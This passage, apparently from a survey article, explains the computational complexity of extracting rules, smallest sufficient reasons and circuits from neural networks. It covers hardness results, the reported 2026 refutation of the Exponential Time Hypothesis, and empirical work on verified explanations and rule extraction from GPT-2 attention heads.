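The rule to check is "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is less than 1". If some true-or-false input satisfies the formula, every clause has value 1 on that input, so the output is q − (q − 1) = 1 and the rule is wrong. If the formula is unsatisfiable, take any input and round each value to 0 or 1. Some clause is false for the rounded values, and its three conditions were already 0 before rounding. That clause contributes nothing and the others contribute at most q − 1 in total, so the output is 0. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Since the rule's condition is very simple, all the difficulty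 comes from the network.

Proving membership in coNP also takes some care, because the input that refutes a rule might be a real number with infinitely many digits. Wurm's evidence for a wrong rule therefore records which ReLU units are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold, rather than the input itself. With those fixed, everything the network computes is linear, so a fast algorithm for linear inequalities can check that a suitable input exists.

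Wurm also proves coNP-completeness for Boolean networks, whose inputs are true or false and whose units are threshold units with weights of −1, 0 or 1. For ordinary if-then rules, though, the network plays no part in that proof. The proof takes an arbitrary formula as the rule's condition and an impossible output as its conclusion, so the rule holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The hardness comes from letting a condition be any logical formula. Rules in the sense used here only list conditions joined by "and", but checking them is still hard for clause networks. The statement "whatever the input, the output is 0" has no conditions, and it is true of a clause network exactly when the network's formula is unsatisfiable, so checking even this one statement is coNP-complete.

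Wurm also found a limit unrelated to computing time. If a network outputs a number rather than a class, and each rule gives a range for that number, then no finite list of rules can fully determine the function the network computes, unless its output is constant. Somewhere the output must rise or fall steadily across a small box of inputs, and one can choose the box so that each rule's condition holds either throughout it or nowhere in it. One can then bend the function slightly inside the box, so that the same output values occur at slightly different places. Every rule still holds, and a ReLU network can compute the altered function. This limit doesn't apply to classifiers, because a ReLU classifier divides its inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, which a finite rule set can describe faithfully as long as conditions may be linear inequalities.

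### Learning rules by asking the network

Query-based methods such as TREPAN do not aim to agree with the network on every input, so the results so far do not directly apply to them. The relevant theory is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner sees random examples from an unknown distribution and may also ask for the correct output on any input it chooses, which is called a membership query. With high probability, it must produce a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small share of that distribution, which here means high fidelity on the kind of inputs that actually occur.

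Feldman's 2006 paper shows that learning is hard when the hypothesis has to be a rule set. Even if the function being learned has a short DNF, no fast algorithm can learn it as a DNF under every distribution unless NP = RP, even if it can query the function. NP = RP would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most researchers think is about as unlikely as P = NP. Leslie Valiant, who introduced the PAC model, had left the question open two decades earlier.

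For decision trees, which TREPAN produces, the corresponding question stayed open until 2023. Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan then proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* that no fast algorithm can solve the problem in general, under the same kind of assumption. Their proof also covers learners that may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs. But it requires the learner's tree to be as small as the smallest tree for the target function, so it left open whether a tree twice that size might be easy to find. In 2024 the same three researchers proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor.

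These proofs also show that a decompositional method cannot, in general, avoid the hardness by using the network's weights. To turn a learner into an algorithm for an NP-hard problem, the reduction must answer the learner's queries, so it must already have a fast program for the target function. One can write that program as a network of threshold units and give the extractor all its weights. An extractor that used them to find a small, nearly correct rule set or tree would solve the same NP-hard problem.

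The difficulty, however, depends heavily on the input distribution. Guy Blanc, Jane Lange, Mingda Qiao and Li-Yang Tan showed in 2022 that if all inputs are equally likely, a polynomial-size decision tree can be learned from queries in time n^O(log log n), which is slightly more than polynomial. The 2023 theorem depends on distributions that concentrate on difficult inputs. TREPAN draws its queries from a model of the training data, which lies between these two cases, and neither theorem establishes how hard TREPAN's task is on a typical data set.

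### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone is consistent with a running time such as 2^√n, which for 100 inputs is about a thousand steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2^n. To argue that the time must be exponential in n, theorists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as well. Under ETH, there is a constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. The clause network has one input per variable, so any faithful extractor would then need time exponential in the number of inputs, even on networks whose rule set is empty.

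That argument no longer works. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a version that a computer had checked, and Anthropic followed with a proof of its own. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses is satisfiable, for any fixed clause length, in time

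(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. The strong version of the hypothesis (SETH), which concerned formulas with longer clauses, is also false. Many lower bounds depended on these two hypotheses. One was that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time. That bound is now known to be false, because one can write the problem as a formula whose number of variables is proportional to n and run the new algorithm on it. Other bounds may still be true, but these hypotheses no longer support them. The claim that extraction must take exponential time even when the rule set is empty is also false, because the new algorithm can decide in less than exponential time whether a clause network ever outputs 1, and can count the inputs on which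 it does.

The theorems in this section do not assume that P ≠ NP. NP-hardness, coNP-completeness and Umans's second-level result rest on fast translations between problems, which are valid either way. The results rule out fast algorithms if P ≠ NP (or, for the learning results, if NP ≠ RP). In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow described P versus NP as still open and did not expect AI to settle it soon. If P did equal NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse, and a fast algorithm could find the smallest rule set whenever that set is short. But the unit that fires when at least half of its inputs are on would still need C(n, n/2) rules.

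The refutation has no practical effect on extraction programs either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. The version that achieves the stated running time needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind the satisfiability solvers in everyday use.

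## What the results mean for interpreting networks, 2020 to 2026

Golea's result is about describing the whole network, but most people who ask for an explanation have a narrower question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why one application failed, and an engineer may want to know which units produce one kind of output. Since 2020, theorists have also classified the computational complexity of these narrower questions.

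Explaining a single decision, rather than the whole network, avoids the problem of length. The unit that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on needs 184,756 rules, but a list of 10 or 11 input values is enough to explain any one of its decisions. Such a list is not necessarily quick to find.

### The smallest reason for one decision

A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a subset of the input's values that fixes the network's output whatever the other values are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how hard it is to find a sufficient reason with the fewest values. When the output is 1, a sufficient reason is a correct rule that applies to the input. It is a prime rule if all its values are needed.

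The example unit has weights 2, 2, 2 and −2 on inputs B, C, D and E, and a threshold of 3. If all four inputs are true, the smallest sufficient reason is "B, C, D". If only E is false, any three of "B", "C", "D" and "not E" form a smallest sufficient reason.

Barceló and colleagues compared threshold units (which they call perceptrons), decision trees and multilayer ReLU networks. In the table, "NP-complete" means both NP-hard and in NP, and "#P-complete" means as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula.

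| Question | Threshold unit | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | fast | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Can changing at most k values change the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| With some values fixed, how many inputs give output 1? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

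Each input to a threshold unit contributes to the sum independently of the others. A greedy procedure can therefore start with every input at its worst value and restore the actual values one at a time, most helpful first, until the output is certain. No other choice of the same number of values can raise the sum further. In the example where all four inputs are true, restoring B, C and D takes the sum past the threshold, while restoring E adds nothing.

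It is easy to check a reason in a decision tree by crossing off the branches that contradict the fixed values and seeing whether all the remaining leaves give the same output. Finding a smallest reason is harder. The fixed values must together remove every leaf with the opposite output, and each value removes only the leaves whose paths require a different value. Choosing the fewest values that do this is a covering problem, much like choosing the fewest prime rules to cover a function, and Barceló and colleagues proved it NP-complete. So the shortest explanation of a decision can be hard to find even in the kind of model that TREPAN produces for people to read.

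Checking a sufficient reason is also hard for a multilayer network. The empty set of values is a sufficient reason for the output 0 only if the network never outputs 1, and deciding this is coNP-complete for the clause networks of the 3-SAT proof. Looking for a small reason adds a search over subsets, which raises the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The proof of this result builds on a problem that Umans had already classified.

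Barceló and colleagues proposed calling one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. By this standard, threshold units and trees are both more interpretable than multilayer networks when the task is to find a smallest reason, as most practitioners would expect, but which of the two is more interpretable depends on the question. They did not claim that this was the right definition of interpretability, and a fast algorithm may still return an explanation that nobody can follow.

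Even for one threshold unit, the problem becomes hard again if a reason has to work for all inputs. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, considered sets of inputs that determine the output whatever values they take. Suppose a unit has inputs with weights 3, 5 and 8, an extra input with weight ½, and threshold 11¼. The extra input matters when the inputs weighted 3 and 8 are on and the one weighted 5 is off, because it raises the sum from 11 to 11½, past the threshold. With threshold 10¼ it would never matter, because no selection from 3, 5 and 8 adds up to 10. Deciding whether the other inputs always determine the output therefore means deciding whether any selection of their weights has a given sum, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. It is hard only when the weights have many digits, because for small whole numbers a table of the possible sums gives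 the answer quickly.

### Finding circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its internal parts. A *circuit* is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole, and researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to study. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer networks, treating each neuron as a separate part. A circuit is "sufficient" if it gives the network's output when the other neurons are removed.

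| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activity of at most k neurons from one input carry its output over to others? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
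| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | fast | open |

A program can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it once. Finding a small circuit for that input is therefore an NP problem, so a program can translate it into a logical formula and pass it to a satisfiability solver. No efficient translation of this kind exists for circuits that must work on every input, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on test data but not on other inputs.

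Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest does not make the problem much easier. For sufficient circuits, and for the removal and copying questions, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast algorithms that come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and schemes that come within any percentage the user chooses. They also ruled out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including one that may be wrong on a small number of cases. These results depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The result about percentages does not by itself rule out a fast algorithm with a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that finding smallest sufficient reasons is NP-hard even for networks with only one hidden layer.

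Some weaker problems are easy. One is finding neurons that respond strongly to every input in one list and weakly to every input in another, since this only requires running the network on both lists. Another is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is sufficient to give the right output but stops being sufficient if one particular, known neuron is removed. For a given input, an algorithm can put the neurons in any order and remove them one at a time from the end. The whole network gives the right output, so if the empty circuit does not, the output must go wrong at some step. Binary search finds such a step in about 20 tests for a million neurons, and the circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal.

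This guarantee is weak, because all the other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of how many superfluous parts it can allow. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which is 1 when an odd number of the values are 1. The network combines the outputs of all six parts with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂.

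| Circuit | What its guarantee means |
|---|---|
| parts 1 to 5 | quasi-minimal: removing part 1 breaks it |
| parts 1, 2 and 3 | removing any single part breaks it |
| parts 2 and 4 | removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| part 1 | no smaller circuit works |

Removing parts one at a time can get stuck at parts 1, 2 and 3, even though part 1 alone would do, because parts 2 and 3 cancel each other and have to be removed together. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the widely used circuit-finding program Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 also removes one component at a time, and is therefore better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than minimal ones.

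### Are trained networks worst cases?

Interpretability researchers can conclude from these theorems that, if P ≠ NP, any method for finding the smallest exact explanations for all networks must sometimes be slow or wrong. Adolfi and colleagues add that there are also theoretical limits on how well fast heuristics can do on hard problems.

The other conclusion is that the theorems matter little in practice, because training does not produce the networks built for hardness proofs, and because users need only approximate fidelity on realistic inputs. Barceló and colleagues themselves list their focus on worst cases as a limitation.

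Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts, and their performance varies greatly between tasks. This is weak evidence about the networks, since a better algorithm might succeed on the same ones. But accepting approximate fidelity doesn't guarantee fast extraction either. Feldman's theorem and the later ones on decision trees already allow some errors, and they still rule out fast general learners when the input distribution is unfavourable. An optimistic argument has to identify a specific property that makes extraction fast and give evidence that trained networks have it.

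Extracting faithful rules is tractable when a network's output depends on very few inputs, whatever the architecture. Boix-Adserà (2024) shows this in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, using an older result on learning from queries. Suppose the output depends on only k of d inputs, but nobody knows which k. If k is small, random queries soon find two input settings with different outputs, because each combination of the k relevant values has probability 1/2ᵏ. A binary search over the inputs where the two settings differ then finds a relevant input in about log₂ d queries. Once all k are found, a table with 2ᵏ rows describes the network exactly. For k = 10, that is 1,024 rows, even if the network has thousands of inputs.

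Boix-Adserà's main result concerns networks that compute the same function as some small decision tree. Each path down from the root of the tree is a list of conditions, such as "x₃ and not x₈". The theorem requires that, for every such path, some fixed weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In symbols, if φ(x) is the list of activations on input x, there must be weights w with

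w · φ(x) = AND(conditions on the path), for every input x, and ‖w‖ ≤ τ.

The bound τ limits the size of the weights. This is a version of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode meaningful features as weighted sums of their activations.

Under this condition, an algorithm can extract a tree no larger than the original whose output differs from the network's on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Its running time is polynomial in the numbers of inputs and internal units, the size of the tree, 1/ε, τ, the maximum size of the activations, and 2ʳ, where r is the tree's depth. The factor 2ʳ disappears if all inputs are equally likely.

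The algorithm starts with single conditions and tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can reproduce each one. It extends only those that pass, adding one condition at a time. The search stays manageable because bounded activations and weights can represent only a limited number of "and" combinations. The algorithm then builds the best tree from the combinations it found.

Boix-Adserà tested a practical version on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs and depths of 2 to 5, with five trees at each depth. At depth 5 there are about 2.5 billion possible combinations, and the most thorough search tested about 540,000, or 0.02 per cent. Four of the five extracted trees matched the originals on 100 per cent of inputs, after rounding, and the fifth matched on 97 per cent. When the search kept only ten combinations at each step, agreement fell to between 69 and 81 per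 cent.

These experiments show that the method can recover a tree from a trained network, at least when the training data come from a small tree, but not that networks trained on real data meet the condition. Boix-Adserà cites many studies in which weighted sums of activations track high-level features, but the theorem requires exact sums for every path of a tree, on every input. Many networks also learn functions that no small tree computes. The theorem is compatible with the hardness results, because unless NP = RP, the networks in those proofs must either violate the condition or compute trees too deep for the algorithm to be fast.

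### What current methods achieve

Programs can already produce provable explanations for small networks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of pixels that guarantee an image classifier's decision. The standard method goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verification program to check whether the decision could change if that pixel were also allowed to vary. It keeps the pixel only if it cannot rule out a change. No single pixel in the final set is unnecessary, though a different set may be smaller.

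Bassan and colleagues sped this up by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the resulting error as a range of possible outputs. Any set of pixels that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails because the merging was too coarse, the program splits some of the merged neurons. The table gives average times per image and weight counts calculated from the published layer sizes.

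| Images | Weights in network | Standard method | With merging | Sufficient explanations from Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |
| Small colour photographs | 4.2 million | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 0.6 million | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 17% |

The traffic-sign network took the longest although it has far fewer weights than the photograph network, so size alone does not determine the time. The guarantee is also narrower than a full sufficient reason, because it covers only changes of at most 0.01 in the released pixels, or 0.001 for the photographs, rather than any value. The explanations were long. With a limit of 100 seconds, those for handwritten digits still contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average.

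Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about a second or less per image, but most of its explanations failed the verifier's check. The changes that broke them were tiny, which counts against the idea that sampling realistic inputs is good enough. But a verifier searches for the worst possible change, which may be very rare among the images a network actually receives.

Hadad and colleagues found a similar trade-off for circuits in small vision networks. On handwritten digits, sampling took 0.3 seconds and found circuits averaging 13 neurons, but only 19 per cent of these stayed close to the full network's output throughout a small neighbourhood of the test inputs. A provable search took about ten minutes and found circuits of 16 neurons, all of which stayed close. Across the four networks tested, it took between 3 and 50 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot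 handle state-of-the-art models.

For language models, researchers have extracted rules without such guarantees. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. These heads combine information from different positions in a text. They first used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The researchers then looked for rules that predict when a feature in a head's output is active. One such rule is "if 'If' appears earlier and the current word is 'then', the feature is active". Several of these rules joined by "or" make an ordinary rule set with two conditions per rule.

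The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. The program used the model's weights to narrow these to 10,000 and ranked them. About 100 rules described most output features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with a dictionary of 2,048 output features. If every feature needed 100 rules, the attention heads alone would need about 29 million rules.

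Some features also need rules about which words are absent. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. A reader who looked only at texts that activate the feature could easily miss this suppression. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such suppression in more than a quarter of first-layer features. Other features depend on how often a word appears, which a list of word pairs cannot express.

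The reported fit probably overstates how faithful the rules are. Friedman and colleagues tested them on the texts that activated each feature most strongly and on random texts that did not activate it. These texts include few near misses, where a rule applies but the feature is inactive. The rules also describe features inside single attention heads rather than the model's final output.

Practical experience has also changed what some interpretability researchers aim for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes one team's move to a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers test their methods on practical tasks that bear on the safety of today's models. The move does not confirm the hardness theorems. A team could make it simply because the models are so large, or because researchers have not found the right units for describing them.
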